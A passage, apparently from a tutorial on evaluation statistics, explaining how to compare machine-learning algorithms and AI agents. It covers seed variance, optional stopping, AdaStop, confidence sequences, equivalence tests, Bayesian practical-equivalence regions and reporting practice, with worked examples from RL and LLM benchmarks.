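| This training method beats that one on tasks of this kind | Both runs and tasks |

Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a claim of the second kind in *SpatialBench*. They tested ten combinations of a model and the software around it on 146 problems in spatial biology, which maps gene activity within tissue. They ran each combination three times on every problem, averaged the three results, and calculated the combination's confidence interval from its 146 averages. The best model in the basic set-up, Opus 4.5, scored 38.4%, with an interval from 31.3% to 45.4%.

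Counting all 438 attempts as independent would have given an interval of about ±4.6 points instead of ±7.1. That would be too narrow, because a model that solves a problem once is likely to solve it again. By a rough estimate from the published numbers, even unlimited attempts at each problem would shrink the interval only to about ±6.6 points, so narrowing it further requires more problems.

GPT-5.2 scored 34.0%, and its interval overlaps heavily with that of Opus 4.5. Since both models faced the same problems, an interval around the average per-problem difference would be more precise. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing such paired differences with their standard errors. Wang estimates the benefit for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores the pairing, the difference between two models that score around 50% must be about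 11 points to be significant. With pairing and several answers per problem, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

Miller also gives formulas for questions that come in related groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings and resamples whole questions, because the answers to two wordings of one question are not independent. It cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

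Small test sets are the worst affected. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each, without retraining them. On the 2024 AIME, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points between evaluations. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. Averaging the 20 evaluations removes most of the noise from random variation in a model's answers, but if the claim is about competition mathematics in general, the choice of problems can still contribute a standard error of up to 9 points.

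Agents that work through many steps vary from one attempt to the next even on larger test sets. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran already trained coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten results were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The variation persisted even when the agents chose the most likely word at every step, which should in theory remove the randomness. Small numerical differences changed a word early on, usually within the first 1% of the record, and the attempts then diverged. In one case, two attempts matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

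Variation between repeated evaluations tends to come from a limited set of tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times, the agent always passed 15 of the 32 scenarios and always failed one. Its results on the other 16 varied, but the standard deviation of the overall score was less than 1 point.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine evaluations of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Nine is far fewer than Verma's 99, but the two numbers are answers to different questions. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of the model Qwen3-32B trained further by reinforcement learning. Using the software it had trained with, it solved 34.4% of the problems, compared with 23.9% for the original model. With ten evaluations of each, that difference is about 16 standard errors, so this trained model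 is clearly better than the original on these 500 problems. But all ten of DeepSWE-preview's evaluations used the model from a single training run, so they can't show how much the gain would vary if its developers repeated the training.

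## When to stop adding runs

Colas and colleagues tested two versions of DDPG after five runs of each, found no significant difference, and tested again with ten. Many researchers do this less formally, running a few seeds, testing, and adding more seeds until p falls below 0.05. This practice, called optional stopping, makes the final p-value too small because each added test is another chance for a false positive.

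*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false positive rates for two equally good treatments, assuming normally distributed data with a known variance and equally spaced looks at the data. The last column gives the stricter threshold that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

| Looks at the data | False positives at p < 0.05 | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
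| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| Unlimited | 100% | |

Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks do so only 14% of the time because each look includes all the earlier runs, so the results tend to agree. The second DDPG test has a p-value of about 0.011, which is below the corrected threshold for two looks.

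The result in the last row of the table holds even though more data tends to bring the observed difference between two identical algorithms closer to zero, because the difference that counts as significant shrinks equally fast. Suppose a researcher looks after 10 runs of each algorithm, then 1,000, then 100,000. At each later look, the old runs make up only 1% of the data, so the test statistic is nearly independent of the previous one and has its own 5% chance of a false positive. If the researcher keeps looking on this schedule indefinitely, a false positive is certain.

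A false positive can take a very long time to appear, and the late ones are small. With 10,000 runs of each algorithm, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations is significant. With five runs of each, the difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations, so a false positive at the first test is much more misleading.

Medical researchers have known about the problem for decades. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits that two-page article with explaining it to clinicians, and in 1998 drug regulators endorsed planned interim analyses with corrected significance thresholds. The same problem now occurs in automated research. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent repeatedly trains and tests robot policies. The system promotes a new policy only if its measured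 gain exceeds a set margin, and a stricter margin reduced false promotions from 0.005–0.021 per run to 0.001.

### Planned looks and fresh seeds

Pocock's correction works only if researchers fix the number of looks in advance. In his example, a trial with five planned looks compared two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other, which gives p ≈ 0.04. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

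Another solution is to start again with new seeds. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) first tested a change to an agent with eight seeds per task and found that nearly all the spread in the results was seed noise. It then planned a new test with 48 fresh seeds per task and calculated the result once, after all episodes had finished. The changed agent completed 45.2% of episodes and the original 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2.

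The second test is valid on its own. But a team that would have published the first test if it had been significant gets two chances at a false positive, which raises the overall rate to almost 10%.

### How AdaStop decides

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) adapted planned looks at the data to comparisons of learning agents. They found that 11 of 18 papers using the MuJoCo robot simulator, all from a 2022 machine learning conference, had only three to five runs per agent. They wanted a test that adds runs only where more are needed and doesn't assume bell-shaped scores.

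The researcher first chooses a batch size $N$ and a maximum number of batches $K$, for example six batches of five runs. AdaStop trains each agent $N$ times and adds up the differences in score. After $k$ batches, the statistic for agents A and B is

$$T_k = \left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_{ij}-b_{ij}\right)\right|,$$

where $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the scores of run $j$ in batch $i$. As in an ordinary permutation test, the program then shuffles the scores between the two agents, but only within each batch, and recalculates $T_k$ up to 10,000 times.

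AdaStop sets the stopping boundary from these shuffled values. It divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ equally between the $K$ batches, so each look adds at most $\alpha/K$ and the total error rate stays within $\alpha$. At later looks, it leaves out the shuffles that would already have crossed an earlier boundary, since the experiment would have stopped there.

Dividing $\alpha = 0.05$ equally among six batches gives each a share of 0.0083. With five runs of each agent, the most extreme of the 126 possible splits has a probability of $1/126 \approx 0.0079$, just below that share. AdaStop can therefore stop after the first batch only if every run of one agent beats every run of the other.

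With more than two agents, AdaStop starts with the pair that has the largest difference and compares that difference with the largest shuffled difference among all undecided pairs. If the pair's difference crosses the boundary, AdaStop marks the two agents as different, removes the pair, and recalculates the boundary for the rest. If the largest remaining difference does not cross the boundary, AdaStop trains another batch. After $K$ batches, it accepts the null hypothesis for every pair still undecided.

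### What AdaStop saves

Mathieu and colleagues measured the savings by applying AdaStop to the SAC and TD3 runs that Colas and colleagues had released. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

| Batches × runs per batch | Maximum runs of each agent | Average runs used | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 8.3 | 60% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 12.1 | 82% |
| 6 × 5 | 30 | 14.5 | 88% |
| 6 × 8 | 48 | 17.3 | 96% |

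Welch's test with a fixed 20 runs of each agent has 84% power on the same data. AdaStop with a maximum of 20 runs has nearly the same power and uses about eight fewer runs per agent on average. This saving depends on a clear difference between the agents. If they were identical, AdaStop would use all 20 runs at least 95% of the time.

AdaStop works badly with very small batches. With one run per batch and up to three batches, it can never find a difference, because there are too few ways to shuffle the scores. Sigaud's lecture slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, summarize AdaStop as adding one seed at a time until the difference is validated. This summary omits the boundaries, so a student who followed it with an ordinary test would be doing optional stopping.

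Mathieu and colleagues also compared PPO, SAC, DDPG and TRPO on five simulated robots, using up to six batches of five runs. On Half-Cheetah, five runs were enough to decide every comparison involving SAC. On Hopper, it took ten runs to show that SAC beat DDPG and TRPO, and SAC was still tied with PPO after 30.

They describe such ties as agents performing equally, which is too strong because even a fixed test with 30 runs per agent would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. An optional shortcut accepts ties early, and on the two-legged Walker2d it ended the experiment after ten runs per agent instead of 30. With ten runs per agent, even if the averages were exactly equal, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 0.94 standard deviations either way.

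### A difference of unknown size

AdaStop's exact guarantee applies only when agents have identical score distributions, and equal means are not enough. Mathieu and colleagues tested it on two agents with equal means. One had steady scores, and the other usually scored slightly lower but scored much higher in 10% of runs. AdaStop still reported a difference in up to 20% of experiments. They recommend allowing at least 30 runs per agent in total to make the comparison of means more reliable, but their main SAC example allows only 20. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time.

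AdaStop's more basic limitation is that it stops when it finds a difference, whether or not the difference matters. On a fast simulator, a researcher could allow batches of 1,000 runs, and AdaStop would correctly report differences too small for anyone to care about.

Stopping early also exaggerates the difference between agents. SAC's true lead over TD3 is 0.93 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed and AdaStop stops after the first five runs of each agent, the observed lead will average about 1.8 standard deviations, nearly twice the true lead, because AdaStop can stop that soon only when every run of one agent scores higher than every run of the other.

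In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) rank several trained robot policies and run more trials on pairs that are hard to separate. They consider an exact tie very unlikely, as White and colleagues would, and test which policy is better, not whether they are exactly equal. Their p-values remain valid whenever the researcher stops, and the method needs up to 50% fewer trials than other rigorous ones. But these are trials of finished policies, not training runs, and the ranking doesn't show how far apart the policies are.

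### The Omega rule

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, share White and colleagues' objection to p-values in simulation studies and propose a stopping rule that ignores significance. Researchers would keep adding runs until the estimated variance settles:

1. Run the simulation at least 30 times.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of each outcome.
3. Divide the variance by the mean and multiply by 100. Call the result $Z$.
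4. Add one run and recalculate $Z$.
5. Record how much $Z$ has changed.
6. Stop when $Q$ changes in a row have all been smaller than a threshold $\Omega$, for every outcome.

They want $\Omega$ and $Q$ to become conventions, like the 0.05 threshold for p-values, but they suggest no value for either and don't try the rule on a model. Its behavior is easy to work out, though. If the standard deviation is small compared with the mean, adding a run to $n$ existing ones changes $Z$ by about

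$$Z_{n+1}-Z_n \approx \frac{Z_n}{n}\left(u^2-1\right),$$

where $u$ is the new run's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The changes shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the rule stops once $n$ is somewhere near $Z/\Omega$.

This makes the stopping point depend on the units. Variance is in squared points and the mean is in points, so $Z$ is in points too. An algorithm with a mean return of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 300 has $Z = 3{,}000$. With $\Omega = 1$ and $Q = 10$, the rule stops after roughly 2,800 runs. If the researcher multiplies every reported return by 0.1, which doesn't change the algorithm, $Z$ falls to 300 and the rule stops after roughly 300 runs.

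The choice of units then determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. In the original points, the 95% interval for the difference between two such algorithms is about ±16 points with 2,800 runs of each, and ±48 points with 300. A lead of 30 points would be distinguishable from zero with 2,800 runs but not with 300.

The rule also works poorly when the mean is close to zero. The OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO averaged 205 points on Half-Cheetah, with a standard deviation of about 570, so its $Z$ is about 160,000. Adding 1,000 points to every return would cut $Z$ to about 27,000 without changing any comparison between algorithms.

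For paired runs, Lofgren and colleagues advise applying the stopping rule to the differences between paired results. If the two algorithms are equally good, the average difference approaches zero, and dividing by it makes $Z$ grow. The changes in $Z$ then don't shrink, so the experiment may never end.

Estimates can still be inaccurate when the rule says to stop. After 300 runs, one more run typically changes the estimated variance by about 0.3%, but the estimate still has a standard error of about 8%. Lofgren and colleagues say that runs after the stopping point "yield no further insight". This confuses a small change from the next run with a small remaining error. The rule also does not depend on how large a difference the researcher needs to detect.

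Unlike optional stopping, this rule gives the researcher little opportunity to stop when chance favors one algorithm, because it depends mostly on how much the scores vary, not on which algorithm is ahead.

### Stopping at a chosen precision

A researcher can keep this advantage by stopping when the confidence interval for the difference is narrow enough. If the interval should extend no more than $w$ points each way, and both algorithms have a standard deviation of about $s$, the experiment needs

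$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{w}\right)^2$$

runs of each. With $s = 300$ and $w = 50$, that is 277 runs. Multiplying every score by 0.1 also multiplies $w$ by 0.1, so the number of runs stays the same.

Suppose a lead of 100 points would matter. An interval slightly less than 100 points wide can't contain both 0 and 100, so the experiment will rule out either a tie or a lead that large. This is true even if the algorithms are identical. In that case, AdaStop uses all its runs and then reports a tie without indicating how close the algorithms are.

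Repeatedly checking the width of the confidence interval does little harm. The experiment tends to stop when the estimated spread happens to be low, which makes the interval slightly too narrow. If it stops with 10% fewer runs than it needs, a nominal 95% interval covers the true difference about 94% of the time. The error can be much larger with only a few runs, so it is safer to start checking after 20 or 30.

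*ERRAND* similarly planned for extra precision. Its plan authorized in advance an extension of one important comparison from eight seeds to eleven.

The drawback is wasted computing when one algorithm is far ahead. If the lead is 1,000 points, a few runs are enough to show that it exceeds 100 points, and the other 270 only make the estimate more precise.

### Intervals that allow constant checking

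A confidence sequence lets the researcher stop early in such cases. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one number of runs, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of runs, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true difference $\theta$:

$$P\left(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n\right) \ge 0.95.$$

With a confidence sequence, the researcher can stop adding runs for any reason, including that the result looks good. The interval is wider than an ordinary one, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that stays less than twice as wide over five orders of magnitude in sample size. That version's guarantee holds for small samples too, but it needs an assumption such as known limits on the scores.

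Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, derived a simpler version for large samples. It uses only the running mean $\bar{y}_n$ and standard deviation $s_n$:

$$\bar{y}_n \pm s_n\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{\alpha}}.$$

The researcher fixes $\rho$ in advance to choose the number of runs at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. To compare two algorithms, the researcher can let each $y$ be the difference in results between one run of the first and one run of the second.

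For SAC and TD3, these differences have a standard deviation of about 2,000 points. The table assumes that the observed lead stays at 1,300 points. It uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.28$, which make the sequence relatively tightest near 100 runs.

| Runs of each | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 580 to 2,020 | 130 to 2,470 |
| 100 | 910 to 1,690 | 690 to 1,910 |
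| 1,000 | 1,180 to 1,420 | 1,090 to 1,510 |

A researcher who would switch from TD3 to SAC only for a lead of at least 500 points could stop after about 60 runs, when the lower end of the interval reaches 500. If the true lead were clearly below 500, the upper end would eventually fall below 500. The middle of the interval still tends to exaggerate the lead when an experiment stops on a good result, so the paper should report the whole interval.

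The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so it shouldn't be used to stop after five runs. Its intervals are also wider because they allow for an unlimited number of runs, which no laboratory can carry out. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, obtain narrower intervals by guaranteeing them only up to a maximum number of runs. For checks at any point between 30 and 300 runs, their simplest version extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for the confidence sequence above and 1.96 for a single planned check. Another version is wider at first and narrower near the maximum, which suits a researcher who expects to use most of the computing budget but wants the option to stop early if one algorithm is far ahead.

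## One comparison reported from start to finish

The p-value for the two algorithms with mean returns of 3,000 and 3,030 depended almost entirely on how many times the experimenter ran them. Someone choosing between them also needs to know the smallest difference that matters for their purpose, and the experimenter should set this number before the first run. Suppose a team already uses algorithm A, which averages 3,000 points, and would switch to algorithm B only if it averaged at least 100 points more.

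The standard deviation between runs is 300 points, and B's observed lead is again 30 points each time. With ten runs of each algorithm, the 95% interval for B's lead goes from −252 to 312 points. B could be much worse or much better than A, so the team has learned almost nothing. With 100 runs of each, the interval goes from −54 to 114. The team can now rule out B being 100 points worse than A, but not 100 points better.

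With 1,000 runs of each algorithm, the interval is 4 to 56, and with 10,000 it is 22 to 38. Both intervals exclude zero, so B really is better, but both end well below 100, so B isn't worth switching to. The team could have stopped at 1,000, because another 9,000 runs of each make the estimate more precise and the p-value far smaller without changing the decision.

### Tests with a threshold in them

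Researchers who want a formal test can build the threshold into the null hypothesis. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a method from drug research, where it can show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms differ by at least the threshold $\delta$, so a significant result is evidence that they don't. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

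$$t_L = \frac{(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)+\delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)-\delta}{\text{SE}}.$$

The algorithms count as equivalent if $t_L$ is significantly above zero and $t_U$ significantly below it. Using the 0.05 threshold for both tests keeps the overall error rate at 5%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the range at once. Checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the range gives the same result.

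| Runs of each | 90% interval for B's lead | p-value of the equivalence test | Equivalent within 100 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −203 to 263 | 0.30 | not shown |
| 100 | −40.1 to 100.1 | 0.0503 | not shown |
| 1,000 | 8 to 52 | about $10^{-7}$ | yes |
| 10,000 | 23 to 37 | practically zero | yes |

The 100-run experiment misses equivalence by a tenth of a point, and it would have passed with 101 runs of each. The two experiments would provide essentially the same evidence, which is a good reason to print the interval next to the verdict.

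By Lakens's formula, if the algorithms performed identically, it would take about 155 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent to within 100 points. An ordinary test needs about 142 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a true lead of 100 points. If the true lead were 30 points, showing equivalence would take about 230 runs of each, because the lead is closer to the 100-point limit.

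A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test, as B's lead does with 1,000 runs. If the observed lead stayed at 30 points, it would also pass with between 101 and about 770 runs of each agent, but it would not be significantly different from zero.

A minimum-effect test checks whether the difference is larger than the threshold. Its null hypothesis is that the difference lies between −100 and 100 points, and the result is significant only if the whole interval lies outside that range. Smiley, Glazier and Shoda (2023), in *Null regions*, point out that an observed difference below the threshold can never be significant in this test, however large the sample. This answers White and colleagues' first objection, since nobody can make a 30-point lead significant by adding runs. But when the lead does matter, the test needs many more runs than an ordinary one.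 If B's true lead were 150 points, an ordinary test would detect it with 80% power after 63 runs of each. Showing that the lead exceeds 100 points would take about 565, because it is only 50 points above the threshold.

Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. Suppose B needed half as much computing as A, so the team would adopt it unless it was at least 100 points worse. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for such cases. The 100-run interval of −54 to 114 rules out a loss that large, so the team could adopt B even though the same data did not answer the original question.

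### Probabilities from a Bayesian analysis

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) proposes replacing significance tests with probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. The method uses a region of practical equivalence, which is the range of differences too small to matter. The researcher starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the difference before seeing any data, and updates it with the scores to get a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that A is better by enough to matter, that B is better by enough to matter, and that the difference lies inside the region.

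With a prior that treats all differences as equally likely, the posterior is a t-distribution centered on the observed difference of 30 points. After ten runs of each algorithm, the three probabilities are about 17%, 52% and 30%. After 100 runs, they are 0.1%, 94.9% and 5.0%, and after 1,000 runs, nearly all the probability is inside the region.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest drawing a conclusion when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%, so the 100-run experiment again falls just short. The two methods agree because, with this prior, the posterior has the same shape as the curve used in the t-test. Most of the improvement over an ordinary test comes from the threshold, which researchers can use with or without Bayesian statistics.

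The Bayesian version does make it easier to account for how bad a wrong conclusion would be compared with reaching none. The 95% rule is right if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad, since $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. If it were only four times as bad, a probability of 75% would be enough.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 54 datasets. They treated accuracies within one percentage point as practically equivalent. An ordinary significance test found 199 significant differences in 540 comparisons. A Bayesian analysis classified 142 of these differences as large enough to matter and 6 as practically equivalent, and left 51 undecided. Of the 341 non-significant comparisons, it classified 74 as practically equivalent, but 40 of those were between two versions of the same program. For most of the others, the data were too weak to support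 any conclusion.

The choice of prior can strongly affect the conclusion when runs are few. Suppose a researcher believes that most changes to an algorithm have little effect, and so chooses as the prior a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 50 points. This prior gives practical equivalence a probability of 95% before any runs. After ten runs of each algorithm, the probability is about 97%, so the researcher could announce equivalence even though the data are also consistent with a lead of 300 points.

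### Where the 100 points come from

All these methods depend on the threshold, which researchers can't calculate from the scores. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) leaves it to the analyst's experience and acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. Benavoli and colleagues justify their threshold of one percentage point only by calling it reasonable for classifiers.

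Medical researchers sometimes have a better basis. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimeter scale. A difference of 9 millimeters counts as important because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Other fields have a shared convention, which no single researcher can adjust to suit a result. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, drug researchers accept two products as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

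Scores in a simulator rarely come with such a standard, but a researcher can often find a practical comparison. If A also gains 100 points from 10% more training, the team can get any smaller improvement by training A slightly longer. Reference scores also help, and Patterson and colleagues recommend including an agent that acts at random and an "oracle" with information the others lack. A gain of 100 points means much more if the random agent scores 2,800 than if it scores zero.

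Without such a basis, researchers use conventions. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive reason for any particular threshold and used 0.10 standard deviations, which is exactly 30 points in this example. If the observed lead stayed at 30, it would equal the threshold, and no number of runs could settle the question. The convention also ties the threshold to the variation between runs, which doesn't affect how much a point is worth.

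Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for choosing a threshold use the smallest difference they have the resources to study reliably. This works badly when runs are easy to add, because the experimenter could again change the conclusion by changing the number of runs. For 80% power in the equivalence test, ten runs of each algorithm give a threshold of about 390 points, and the 30-point lead counts as equivalence. With 1,000 runs, the threshold is 39 points and the result is undecided. With 10,000 runs, it is 12 points, and the same lead is large enough to matter.

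Researchers can also choose a threshold to suit the result. With 1,000 runs of each algorithm, they could call A and B equivalent by setting the threshold above 52 points, or call B's lead important by setting it below 4. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of real data from several studies, shows that the choice can matter in practice. One study showed equivalence at a threshold of 0.15 standard deviations but not at 0.10. Another gave p = 0.051 at the declared threshold of 0.20, which the paper reports as inconclusive.

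Writing the threshold into a plan before the runs, as Reveron-Fonseca did, prevents the most obvious abuse, but someone who has seen a pilot can still plan around a convenient number. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* argues that choosing a threshold always requires judgement, and that stating and justifying it at least lets others criticize it. Readers can also reject the threshold, because it affects only the verdict and not the interval of 4 to 56 points. A reader who thinks 20 points matter can see from the interval that the experiment leaves open whether the difference is that large, which a p-value alone would not show.

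### Training both algorithms on the same seeds

How much paired seeds narrow the interval depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores from each seed. With $n$ seeds, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

With equal standard deviations, this variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, so pairing has the same effect on it as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, ten pairs give a standard error of 42 points, the same as 100 independent runs of each algorithm. At 0.2, ten pairs are equivalent to only 12.5 independent runs of each. With no correlation, pairing slightly widens the confidence interval, from ±282 to ±303 points with ten runs, because a t-test on ten differences has fewer degrees of freedom. A negative correlation increases the variance.

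*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* studies a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learns to set taxes, either with or without the option of paying a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave a much wider interval, −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The paper suggests that each seed led the government to one of a few tax regimes, and that the basic income only adjusted that regime.

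Two different learning algorithms may have much less in common after training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical networks diverge, although this sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes pairs of networks that shared a seed but differed in one weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one of them. After long training, these pairs disagreed on 5.14% of outputs, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds, but they disagreed much less after short training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent caused roughly as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness.

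Two algorithms with different update rules usually differ by more than that after their first update. In reinforcement learning, they also begin to collect different experience. Their scores then stay correlated mainly through lasting features that the seed controls, such as the layout of a maze. Pairing is still a sensible default because it takes so little extra work, but researchers should measure the correlation before planning fewer runs.

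Giving two agents the same seed also doesn't guarantee that they face the same conditions. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses a single random number generator for everything. An agent with a larger network draws more random numbers for its initial weights, so its environment starts in a different state. Separate generators for the agent and the environment prevent this.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* compares its agent with a standard learner on 50 shared seeds. The agent has to work out a hidden rule that changes how the environment behaves, while the standard learner knows the rule from the start. In a simulated gene therapy task, the agent averaged 83.6 points and the standard learner 83.7, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.3 to 0.1. In a traffic-light task, the averages were 64.2 and 64.3, with an interval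 from −0.4 to 0.2.

If the runs are treated as independent, the published intervals for the separate averages imply an interval for the difference of about ±0.21 points for gene therapy and ±0.39 for traffic. The paired analysis gives ±0.2 and ±0.3. Pairing therefore made almost no difference to the interval for gene therapy and perhaps narrowed the one for traffic a little, although the paper's rounding makes this estimate rough.

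The paper concludes that its agent finishes within one point of the informed learner. The intervals support this equivalence claim, even for a threshold of half a point. The paper doesn't explain why one point is the right threshold, but we can compare it with the improvement still available. The researchers calculated that the optimal policy scores 68.3 on the traffic task, so one point is about a quarter of that improvement. The intervals cover only variation between training seeds. All the agents faced the same 50 evaluation seeds, and a different set might have given a slightly different result.

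### What to report

A report of a comparison like this should include:

- The claim and its scope. Runs on one task can show that B beats A on that task with those settings, but not that B is the better algorithm in general.
- What counts as one observation. For a claim about algorithms it is a complete training run, because episodes and checkpoints from the same run share that run's luck.
- How the team set the number of runs, including any looks at the results along the way, because these change the error rate.
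- The tuning budget for each algorithm. Patterson and colleagues show a deep Q-learning agent doing poorly on a moon-landing task with settings from another environment, and much better after they retuned it.
- Every run's score, because an average can hide separate groups. The automata-learning paper plots all 50 scores for each method. For a learner that didn't know the hidden rule, the plot shows a dense cluster of low scores and a wide spread of higher ones.
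- The difference between the algorithms with its interval, because readers can't calculate a paired interval from two separate ones.
- The smallest difference that matters, with the reason for it and when the team chose it, so that readers can judge the verdict or substitute their own threshold.

A p-value is still useful when an exact tie is plausible, such as after rewriting the code for speed. A very small p-value then suggests a bug, but a large one doesn't show that the rewrite is correct, so that claim needs an equivalence test. P-values also help a laboratory that screens 50 modifications with a few runs each, because it needs a rule with a known error rate to decide which ones should get more runs.

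Over 1,000 independent training runs of each algorithm on this task, B averaged 30 points more than A, with a 95% interval from 4 to 56. The team had decided beforehand to switch only for a lead of at least 100 points, because A gains that much from 10% more training. The team will therefore keep using A, even though B is slightly better.
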